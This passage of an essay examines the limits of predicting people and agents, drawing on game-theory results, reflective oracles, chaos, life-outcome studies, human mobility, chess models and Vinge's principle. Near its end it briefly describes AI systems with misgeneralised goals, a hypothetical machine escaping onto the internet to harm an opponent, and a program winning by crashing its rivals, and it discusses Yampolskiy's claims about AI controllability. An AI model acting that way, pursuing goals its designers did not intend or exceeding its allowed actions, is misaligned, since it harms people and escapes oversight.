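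Giving some probability to every computable strategy, as Solomonoff induction does, wouldn't solve the problem, because the best response to such a belief is generally not computable. So two players who reasoned this way would each use a strategy that the other had left out.

### The Foster–Young theorem

Nachbar's objection concerns particular kinds of belief, but Foster and Young prove that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn.

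In the main example, A and B play matching pennies with a different prize for each outcome. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. If A predicts that B will probably show tails, A will certainly show tails. If B is a good predictor, B will foresee this and show heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them must choose at random, and the other must know the approximate probabilities.

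But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are exactly equally good. Suppose B predicts from the record that A will show heads with a probability of 12.7%. B's expected value from showing heads is 0.127 times the value of buying A a cone plus 0.873 times the value of eating the chips. B's expected value from showing tails is 0.127 times the value of drinking the coke plus 0.873 times the value of buying A a milkshake. The values B places on these outcomes could be any numbers within some range, so the probability that the two sums are exactly equal is zero. The record can lead B to only finitely many different predictions by any given round, so the probability of a tie in any round is also zero. So in every round, at least one player is predicting badly.

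James Jordan had already used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who don't look ahead. Foster and Young extend it to players who also care about future rounds. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The underlying game has two players and is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. In every Nash equilibrium, both players use all of their options with positive probability.
- Before the first round, small random amounts from a continuous range change the payoffs. Both players know how likely each change is, but each learns only their own payoffs.
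- Both players are perfectly rational, may care less about later rounds than earlier ones, and learn about each other only from observed actions.

If the random changes are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and the two never settle near a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities approaches zero, which allows for occasional bad forecasts. The proof shows that if both players learned to predict, they would at some point have to randomise for many rounds in a row. That would again require exact ties, which have probability zero.

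The theorem is about the players' predictions of each other, and someone watching the game may do much better. Foster and Young mention a simple learning rule in which each player assumes the other will choose heads as often as in the past. In matching pennies, the long-run share of heads then approaches its equilibrium value, and an observer can forecast it, although the players still predict each other badly from one round to the next.

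The result also relies on perfect rationality, which makes a player switch from always heads to always tails because of the slightest difference in expected value. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young showed that players who are only almost rational can do much better by testing their beliefs about each other against recent actions and replacing those that fail. Their strategies can be close to an equilibrium almost all the time, even if they start with no knowledge of each other's payoffs. The 2001 theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt that real people or programs, which are never perfectly rational, can learn to predict each other.

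### Reflective oracles

Perfectly rational players can learn to predict each other under different assumptions. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A program can query it about whether some program, possibly itself, outputs Left with a probability above any chosen fraction, such as 1/2. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is higher and "no" if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

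This exception avoids the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting Left is above 50%, then outputs Right if the answer is "yes" and Left if it is "no". If the probability were above 50%, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, and the program would never output Left. If it were below 50%, the oracle would have to answer "no", and the program would always output Left. The probability must therefore be exactly 50%, and the oracle has to answer "yes" half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove by a fixed-point argument that an oracle can give consistent answers about all such programs at once.

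A reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem. If a program may run forever, the oracle answers as if the program had some chance of outputting Left or Right instead, and nobody can tell from the answers that it has done so.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used these oracles to build a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses. The class includes every computable strategy and also strategies that consult the oracle. A player who believes the others are using strategies from this class can ask the oracle which action is best, and the resulting strategy is also in the class. Each player's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this still holds when the other players are equally powerful and reason in the same way.

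In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round will eventually choose heads and tails about equally often. When both options are equally good, the oracle's random answer decides between them. Wyeth and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the Foster–Young theorem, because the players' payoffs must be computable and arbitrary small changes to them are not allowed. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two options exactly equal in value. Nachbar's result doesn't apply either. It requires every random strategy in the class to have a predictable counterpart that always chooses actions to which the random strategy gives at least some fixed probability. Some strategies in this class have no such counterpart.

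Wyeth and colleagues also say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. They extend the work to players who don't know what game they are playing or even that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling. From time to time, they choose a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. The probability that each player's strategy is close to the best response then approaches 100%.

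All of these strategies can be made limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but there is no general way to know how close the current guess is. The halting problem is also limit-computable, because a program can guess "runs forever" until it sees the Target stop. So, like Solomonoff induction, the oracle avoids Putnam's argument because it is not an algorithm that gives a reliable answer at a known time.

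The players also have to use the same reflective oracle, because different oracles can give different answers about the same programs, and players with different oracles might mispredict each other. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for people who share a culture or for the parts of a single mind. An agent that uses one oracle to predict both its surroundings and its own later choices doesn't have this problem.

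## Do the results limit forecasts of people?

The theorems limit forecasts of a person only if that person can imitate any program, and undecidability also requires a question with no time limit. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) nevertheless applies the theorems to human choices. He argues that even if fixed laws determine our decisions, nobody can in general predict those decisions, and that this explains why we feel free.

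### Lloyd's theorem

Lloyd assumes that a decision is a physical process and that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including its random parts. Each "decider" then corresponds to a program that takes a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. People are deciders, and so is a dog that has to fight or flee. A method that could predict which of the three outcomes will happen, for every decider and every question, would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

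Real decisions usually have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders that must answer by a deadline, and counts no answer as a no. Simulation can predict their decisions, but the time hierarchy theorem implies that any method that works for all of them must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide. The same limit applies to deciders that try to predict their own decisions.

The proof supports nothing stronger than "sometimes". Lloyd also writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must "on average" do at least as much computation as we do. That doesn't follow, because the theorem doesn't show how common the hard cases are.

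Lloyd's own lunches are a counterexample. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time, felt that anything was possible, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew that he would, without simulating his brain or needing a method that works for all deciders.

Lloyd's argument also has a gap. His assumptions imply that every person behaves like some program, but the theorem requires the converse, that people can behave like any program, or at least like the one that defeats the Predictor. A thermostat also obeys the laws of physics, yet Lloyd agrees that it is fully predictable.

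### A person with pencil and paper

Turing came close to stating the converse in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, where he remarked that a person with paper, pencil and eraser, and under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine.

Suppose Ann agrees to work through by hand any program she is sent, and to say "Right" if it stops. If she never dies, never makes a mistake and never runs out of paper, no algorithm can tell for every program whether she will say "Right". The undecidability comes entirely from the programs, because Ann predictably does what the instructions require at each step.

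The real Ann can complete only a limited number of steps in her life. If she completes one every second, eight hours a day, for fifty years, she will complete about 526 million. An ordinary laptop can run the same program for that many steps in seconds or minutes, so a Predictor could know the result before she starts. The Predictor would be less sure whether she will keep her promise, but that depends on her patience, not on computability.

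Without paper, a person has only the finite memory of one brain. Lloyd acknowledges in passing that a universal machine must be able to add memory as needed.

### Must a Predictor copy the person?

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, also overstate Lloyd's result at first, writing that predicting an agent "typically" takes longer than the agent needs to decide. They later quote his more careful wording. Their main objection is that time is the wrong thing to consider when asking whether people have free will.

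Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John Smith, who can make thousands of breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan John and his apartment one evening, lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer simulate his night. The computer may arrive at "omelette" before John does or long afterwards. Krumm and Müller argue that this timing can't matter to whether his choice was free. They care whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife to get the answer.

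If it did, they say that John has "computational sourcehood". They conjecture that most programs have this property, meaning that a universal machine can reproduce their outputs only by going through their steps in some form. Prediction would still be possible, but an exact prediction would usually contain a copy of the Target.

They could not prove the conjecture, or even find a satisfactory exact statement of it. It can't hold for every program. If a program calculates an enormous prime number and then stops without any output, a universal machine can recognise the program and skip the calculation. A universal machine could also encrypt nearly all of its working memory, so that no simple method of reading the memory would reveal the steps the machine was simulating. They end by suggesting that the simulation should preserve similarities between the program's states, but they do not define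 "similar".

Even a proof would apply only to machines that can reproduce every program's output exactly. A neighbour who has noticed that John makes the omelette every year on his wedding anniversary can predict it without being such a machine or knowing why he does it.

### Chaos and chance

A more serious limit is that nobody can measure a person exactly. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially, as they did for the number *r* in the first section. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculates how fast such errors grow in a simplified game of pinball.

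A ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. Suppose the Predictor's estimate of the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*. Because the disk is curved, the surface angle where the ball hits differs from the angle at the predicted point by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this difference, so the ball's direction is off by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time the ball has travelled 5 cm to the next disk, the error in its position is at least 2*L*/*R* = 5 times as large as *d*.

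After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, has become 2.4 cm, and the Predictor can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about four bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out even that, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

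Heninger concludes that there is a limit to how well anyone can play pinball. A commenter on the forum version, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objects that this doesn't follow from the unpredictability of an idealised ball with no player. The objection seems right, and the best evidence for it is Heninger's own point that professional players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them.

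Whether people are like the disks or the ramps depends on what one wants to predict. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds examples of both chaotic and regular behaviour at almost every scale, from single neurons to road traffic. The retina, for example, responds the same way to every flash of a light that flashes fewer than 9 times a second. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic.

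The evidence is ambiguous about whether the normal electrical activity of the brain as a whole is chaotic or merely noisy, and researchers disagree. The activity is clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, when forecast errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At 0.4 seconds per doubling, measurements ten billion times as precise would extend a forecast by only about 13 seconds.

AI Impacts concludes that nobody can completely predict a human brain. That is plausible, but most forecasts of people don't require complete prediction. For example, any chaos in Lloyd's neurons never changed his lunch order. AI Impacts itself says it is clearly false that human behaviour is unpredictable in every respect.

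If the brain sometimes amplifies the random motion of atoms enough to change a choice, the best possible forecast of that choice is a probability. This would be a limit in principle, like undecidability, but with a different cause. More computing time would not remove either limit. Chaos also limits forecasts, but exact measurements would remove that limit.

### Individual lives

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge, the largest test of how well scientists can predict individual lives, and analysed it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The data came from a study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, tested the children, and visited their homes.

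The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the time from the child's birth to age 9. The teams had to predict six facts about the family when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training. The teams could train their models on the answers for half of the families, and the organisers used the other half for scoring.

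They measured accuracy by *R*², which is 0 for a Predictor that gives every family the average result and 1 for one that is always exactly right. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with only four pieces of information: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

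The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes. All the teams tended to be wrong about the same families, which suggests that better methods would not have helped much with the same data.

A forecast with a low *R*² can still be useful, especially for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had a caregiver who had been laid off, which makes the scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half 10%. A Predictor that knows every family's exact risk would get an *R*² of only about 0.03, although a housing charity could use its forecasts to find the families at five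 times the risk of the rest.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed about the children's grades. They conducted 114 interviews and deliberately chose many children who had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. The interviewer who led each conversation didn't know which. Grades run from 1 to 4:

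| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He attended online school from the basement that term, and often played video games there |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents and aunt supported the family |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but they physically fought |

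Another child, Bella, was doing well at age 9. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school, none of which a survey at age 9 could have recorded.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is how far the model's prediction is from the true average for those people. Better data could reduce the irreducible error, so "irreducible" doesn't have Wolfram's meaning here.

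Collecting more facts about each family lowers irreducible error but can raise learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 facts had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible kinds of family, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model trained on about 2,000 families must therefore extrapolate to nearly all of these kinds. Interviewing more families would reduce learning error, but it would not reveal that Bella's father was going to die.

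The interviews don't show how much each kind of error contributes. They also took place after the events, when it is easy to find a plausible cause for a bad term. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be the norm for surveys that look years ahead, but they make an exception for very short forecasts and outcomes that earlier results predict well. Some outcomes seem easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports successful predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, although that result may not apply to children today.

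### Daily movements

People's daily movements are much easier to predict than their grades six years later. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Chaoming Song and colleagues used three months of records from about 50,000 mobile-phone users to estimate that an ideal predictor could correctly predict a person's location in the next hour 93% of the time.

*The impact of human mobility data scales and processing on movement predictability* explains that they divided each person's record into hours and noted which phone mast the person was near. They then measured how far a data-compression method could shorten the record, and used this to estimate the entropy *S*, the average uncertainty about the person's next location. The record of a regular life compresses well because the same sequences repeat. Entropy is measured here in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair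 coin toss.

To turn entropy into a limit on accuracy, they used a result called Fano's inequality. If a person has *N* possible locations, the highest possible accuracy *Π* satisfies

*S* = −*Π* log₂ *Π* − (1 − *Π*) log₂(1 − *Π*) + (1 − *Π*) log₂(*N* − 1).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The last term is the uncertainty about which of the other places is right if that guess is wrong. For someone with 75 possible locations and an entropy of 0.8 bits, a typical figure in the study, the equation gives an accuracy of about 93%.

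Much of that accuracy comes from people staying where they are. Someone who is at home at 2 a.m. will almost certainly be at home at 3 a.m. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) instead estimates how well a Predictor could name the next *different* place a person goes to. For 604 people tracked by phone GPS, the limit was about 71%. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) reviews other estimates, including one of 81–85% from a study that took into account which places a person could reach in time.

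Some of the calculations may also be wrong. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) points out that some researchers may have measured entropy using one logarithm base and solved the equation using another. With 75 locations and a true entropy of 2 bits, the limit is about 80%, but measuring the entropy with natural logarithms and putting the result into the equation above would give 87%.

Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, think the limits are too low instead. They report that neural networks predicted people's locations more accurately than the supposed maximum. An earlier team had estimated a limit of 88% accuracy and then reached 91% with a simple method. Kulkarni and colleagues blame the compression method, which misses long-term patterns and so makes people look less regular than they are.

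The 93% figure therefore depends on how large a "place" is, how long a time step is and whose movements the data cover. It isn't a constant of human nature, although *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) still reports it as a theoretical upper bound. *Multiscale entropy rate analysis of complex mobile agents* notes that Song's team studied mainly city dwellers who used their phones regularly. The estimate also assumes that the Predictor knows only a person's past locations and not, for example, that their diary lists a dentist appointment next week.

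### Choices in experiments

Psychologists can control what a person sees before a choice, which supplies much of the information that a forecast would otherwise lack. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. When tested on people whose choices were not in its training data, Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes.

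Centaur receives each person's earlier choices in the experiment before it predicts the next one, and critics suspect that it relies heavily on them. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for some experiments with a command to always give the same answer. In some of these experiments, Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the psychologists' models did. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, found that it could repeat sequences of up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven.

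These are strong objections to the claim that Centaur works like a human mind. They matter less to a Predictor, who can use the fact that people often repeat their last choice. But they suggest that Centaur may fail in situations unlike those in its training data, where it can't rely on the same patterns.

Other researchers build "digital twins", language models that are given a long description of one person and asked to answer questions as that person would. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared people with their twins in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but a model given only each person's demographic details did just as well. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only about 0.2.

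Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low, because people often give similar answers. If almost everyone rates a product 4 out of 5, a Predictor that always answers "4" will rarely be far off, but its answers don't distinguish one person from another. The detailed descriptions improved the correlation, so the twins captured a little of what distinguishes people.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built models of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The models matched about 69% of people's answers to a social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. A Predictor can't be expected to do much better than 81% without knowing what changed their minds.

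### Chess moves

In chess, the Predictor can see the whole position and has millions of recorded games to learn from. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used such games to train neural networks called Maia, each on players of a particular strength. Maia predicted between 46% and 52% of human moves. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, predicted at most about 41%, because it is built to find the best move rather than the one a person is likely to play.

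Even in a game with no hidden information, Maia is wrong about half the time. It has no data on what a player has noticed, feared or studied the night before. Versions that the team later trained on individual players' games did better by a few percentage points.

Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess*, predicts a probability for every legal move instead of predicting which move the player will make. The model's only inputs are the player's rating, which measures skill, and a strong chess program's evaluation of each move. In its basic form, the model expresses each move's probability as a power of the best move's probability, with higher powers for worse moves.

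Suppose a position has three legal moves, with powers 1, 2 and 3. The probabilities *p*, *p*² and *p*³ must add up to 1, so *p* is about 54% and the other moves have probabilities of 30% and 16%. For a player who is twice as sensitive to differences between moves, the powers become 1, 4 and 9, and the probabilities are 71%, 25% and 4%. Stronger players are therefore easier to predict in this position, as long as the Predictor can tell which move is best.

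To detect cheating, Regan compares the number of times a player chose the move the program rates best with the number the model predicts. He can do this without predicting any particular move correctly. If the chance of a match is 50% on each of 400 moves, the player should match the program about 200 times, with a typical deviation of 10. A player with that rating would be very unlikely to match it 250 times. Regan also has to correct for the influence of one move on the next.

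### Why groups are easier to forecast

The same arithmetic makes groups of people easier to forecast than individuals, because unrelated surprises partly cancel out. If each of 10,000 families has a 6% risk of eviction, a forecast of 600 evictions will typically be off by only about 24, even though nobody can say which families will lose their homes. Lundberg and colleagues also note that researchers can estimate a group's average well even if its members vary a great deal.

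The surprises don't cancel out if the same event affects everyone. For *n* families, each with risk *q*, the typical error in the forecast share is the square root of

*q*(1 − *q*) × ((1 − *ρ*)/*n* + *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two families. With no correlation, the error shrinks towards zero as the group grows. With a correlation of only 0.01, the typical error for 10,000 families rises from 24 to about 239, and adding more families hardly reduces it. A recession or a change in the law can create such a correlation, and so can a published forecast that people react to.

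A forecast for a group also avoids most of the difficulty of forecasting for an individual. A city's housing department can correctly predict how many families will need help without knowing whether Bella's family will be one of them.

### Could undecidability explain any of these failures?

Every forecast in these studies had a deadline: a grade at age 15, the next place, the next answer or the next move. Such questions are decidable, so undecidability can't explain the errors. A lack of computing power could in principle explain them, since nobody can yet simulate a human brain in enough detail to predict a choice. But the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge worked from survey answers that were six years old, and had no description of anyone's brain to simulate.

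We have to invent an example of a human decision that undecidability affects. Suppose a mathematician tests the even numbers by hand, from 4 upwards, and vows to retire as soon as she finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Such a number would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Computers have already checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding one, and she couldn't test that many in 600 million years at a hundred numbers a second, so we can safely predict that she won't retire for this reason. The question would be as hard as the conjecture itself only if an endless line of successors continued her search without a mistake. For it to be undecidable in Turing's sense, they would also have to carry out any program that anyone gave them, not just this search.

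## Can a less capable predictor forecast a more capable agent?

Someone who always loses to a chess program usually can't predict its next move, but can be almost certain of losing the next game. As the program gets stronger, its moves become harder to predict while the result becomes easier to predict. The halting theorem doesn't limit either prediction, because the program chooses each move in a finite time and every game ends.

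### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out everything such a character would think of, an author would have to be just as intelligent. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, claims more generally that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

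Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997:

1. Suppose Ann can say, in every position, which move Deep Blue would make.
2. Whenever it is her turn in a game, she can make that move herself.
3. She then plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Ann plays worse than Deep Blue, so there are positions in which she can't say what it would do.

A reader objects in a comment below the entry that Ann could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle she could, but Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second. If Ann examined one position a minute without sleeping, she would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work.

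With a copy of the program and a fast computer, Ann could read off Deep Blue's move in time. She could also play as well as Deep Blue by relaying its moves, which is how people cheat at chess. *Four Data Science Curveballs* describes modern chess engines as vastly stronger than all human players even on ordinary hardware, so cheating doesn't need special equipment. Ann herself would be no better at chess, so step 3 would be true only of Ann and her computer together.

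Arbital allows for this by limiting the principle to what people can predict "without machine aid", so it applies to a Predictor who has to keep up with the game alone. A weak Predictor with a copy and enough time only has to be able to follow instructions, even without any skill at chess. The obstacle is the amount of calculation required, as it was for Predictors trying to run ahead of a program.

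The principle also doesn't apply to very simple games. Most adults can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can play it better. And an agent can be hard to predict without being more capable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of an AI that is worse than people overall but considers options that people tend to overlook.

### How many moves can a weaker player predict?

The argument shows only that Ann will fail in some positions. A much weaker player may still predict most of a stronger player's moves.

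Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks to predict how the chess engine Stockfish 16 would rate each legal move. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, but the networks predicted its ratings from the current position alone. Their training data included 15.3 billion of Stockfish's ratings, which would take a single copy of the engine about 24 years to produce. To play a game, a network chose the move with the highest predicted rating. According to *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), the best network chose Stockfish's top move 63.5% of the time.

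That was enough to play at grandmaster level against people online, but not to match Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, the largest network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. With that gap, the weaker side can expect to score about 9% of the points. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy is "still beyond reach".

Networks that predict more of Stockfish's moves usually play better, but not always. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compares several smaller networks. One that matched Stockfish on 22% of moves was rated 1075, and one that matched it on 40% was rated 1521. But a network that matched it on 29% was rated 1078, lower than one that matched it on 27% and was rated 1186. One reason may be that a position can have several strong moves, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) points out, so a move that differs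 from Stockfish's is not necessarily worse.

Matching an engine's move is also sometimes easy. If only one move saves the queen, a beginner may find it. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* therefore treats agreement with an engine on an obvious move as much weaker evidence than agreement where many moves are nearly equal. A Predictor can get all the obvious moves right and still lose the game by misjudging one difficult position.

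### Forecasting the result but not the moves

Chess ratings, known as Elo ratings, predict results without any information about moves. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or 10/11 ≈ 0.91, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, or 100/101 ≈ 0.99. The official table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), differs slightly because it is based on a bell curve:

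| Rating lead | Expected score by the formula | Expected score in the official table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Real results come close to these figures, even for very uneven games. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas, who looked at 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5%. Even if every rating gap had been the smallest possible, 601 points, the formula would have predicted a score of about 193 and the official table 195. Many of the gaps must have been larger, so ratings seem to slightly overstate how well heavy favourites will score.

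Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named for the state of mind in which an observer is less sure of a capable agent's exact actions but more sure of the final outcome. This differs from ordinary ignorance of what an opponent will do. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win far more often.

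Suppose the observer always assigns a total probability of 10% to moves that look like blunders. The observer is unsure whether they really are blunders, and Deep Blue will generally play one only if it is better than it looks. RandomBlue plays one 10% of the time regardless, so it has only about a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 moves without any. A surprising move should therefore lower the observer's estimate of the opponent's chances if Deep Blue played it, and raise it if RandomBlue did. As the observer's forecasts improve, RandomBlue gets stronger, and with perfect forecasts it would play exactly like Deep Blue, as Vinge's principle implies.

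A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, mentions the extreme case of an opponent who chooses among all legal moves at random. A player never knows this opponent's next move but can be fairly confident of winning.

The observer can forecast the same moves but different results only because nobody can calculate all the games that might follow. Classical Bayesian decision theory, like ordinary probability theory, doesn't allow for such limits on calculation. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this makes it a poor tool for reasoning about agents whose exact actions one can't work out.

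### When outcome forecasts work

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, describes visiting an unfamiliar city where a friend drives him to the airport. He can predict the destination but not the turns, as with the delivery robot on its way to the post room. To predict the destination, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

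A commenter replies that a thermostat is just as predictable. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat and the driver each adjust their actions to keep the result the same, so a change in the weather or a closed road affects their actions more than the result.

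An outcome forecast therefore needs a known goal and some measure of the Target's ability. It also needs a closed domain, where the Predictor knows every kind of action the Target can take. In chess, the rules specify the goal and the possible moves, and ratings measure ability. Outside games, each of these conditions can fail.

Even in chess, a grandmaster who has taken a bribe may be trying to lose. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its designers assume that finding the square is its goal, but it may have learned to prefer red ground, which would fit its behaviour in training equally well. If it later gets hold of red paint, it may paint every floor red.

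Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting an AI from its goal usually begs the question. If its "goal" is only a summary of how it behaves, we need to know its behaviour before we can know its goal. If it acquired the goal in training, nobody can be sure what that goal is. They accept that a known, hand-built goal would solve the problem, but say the most promising AI systems don't have one. Their argument seems too strict about summaries of behaviour, because a consistent record is some evidence of future behaviour. But the record is least useful when the Target gets an option it never had before, such as the paint.

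A measure of ability may not carry over to new conditions. On the chess website Lichess, the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish had a rating of 2713 against programs. Comparing 2895 with 2713 would suggest that the network should score about 74% against Stockfish, but their tournament ratings imply 9%. For most tasks outside games, nobody has thousands of comparable results to calculate a rating from.

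The Target may also have actions that the Predictor hasn't considered. In a far-fetched example from Arbital, a tic-tac-toe machine can only draw against a careful human until it turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) reports a similar real case. Students had written programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program learned to place its marks extremely far away, and its opponents crashed because they ran out of memory trying to represent the board. A forecast based only on skill at the game would have missed this way of winning.

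### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof.

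This is the Deep Blue argument applied to decisions in general, and it has the same gap, because a person who ran a copy of the agent could predict its decisions without becoming any smarter. The proof also shows at most that a person will fail to predict some decisions. If a superintelligence is trying to help and someone asks it for the sum of 2 and 2, we can expect it to answer 4.

Yampolskiy accepts that people may still be able to predict such a system better than chance, and to predict overall outcomes. But he concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That would follow only if safety required predicting every action. The programmers of a chess engine can prove that it will never make an illegal move, even if they don't know which moves it will make.

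His better argument against relying on outcome forecasts is that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable outcome, and most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. We can know that a driver will reach the airport in time without knowing whether he will run a red light on the way.

### The prediction problem

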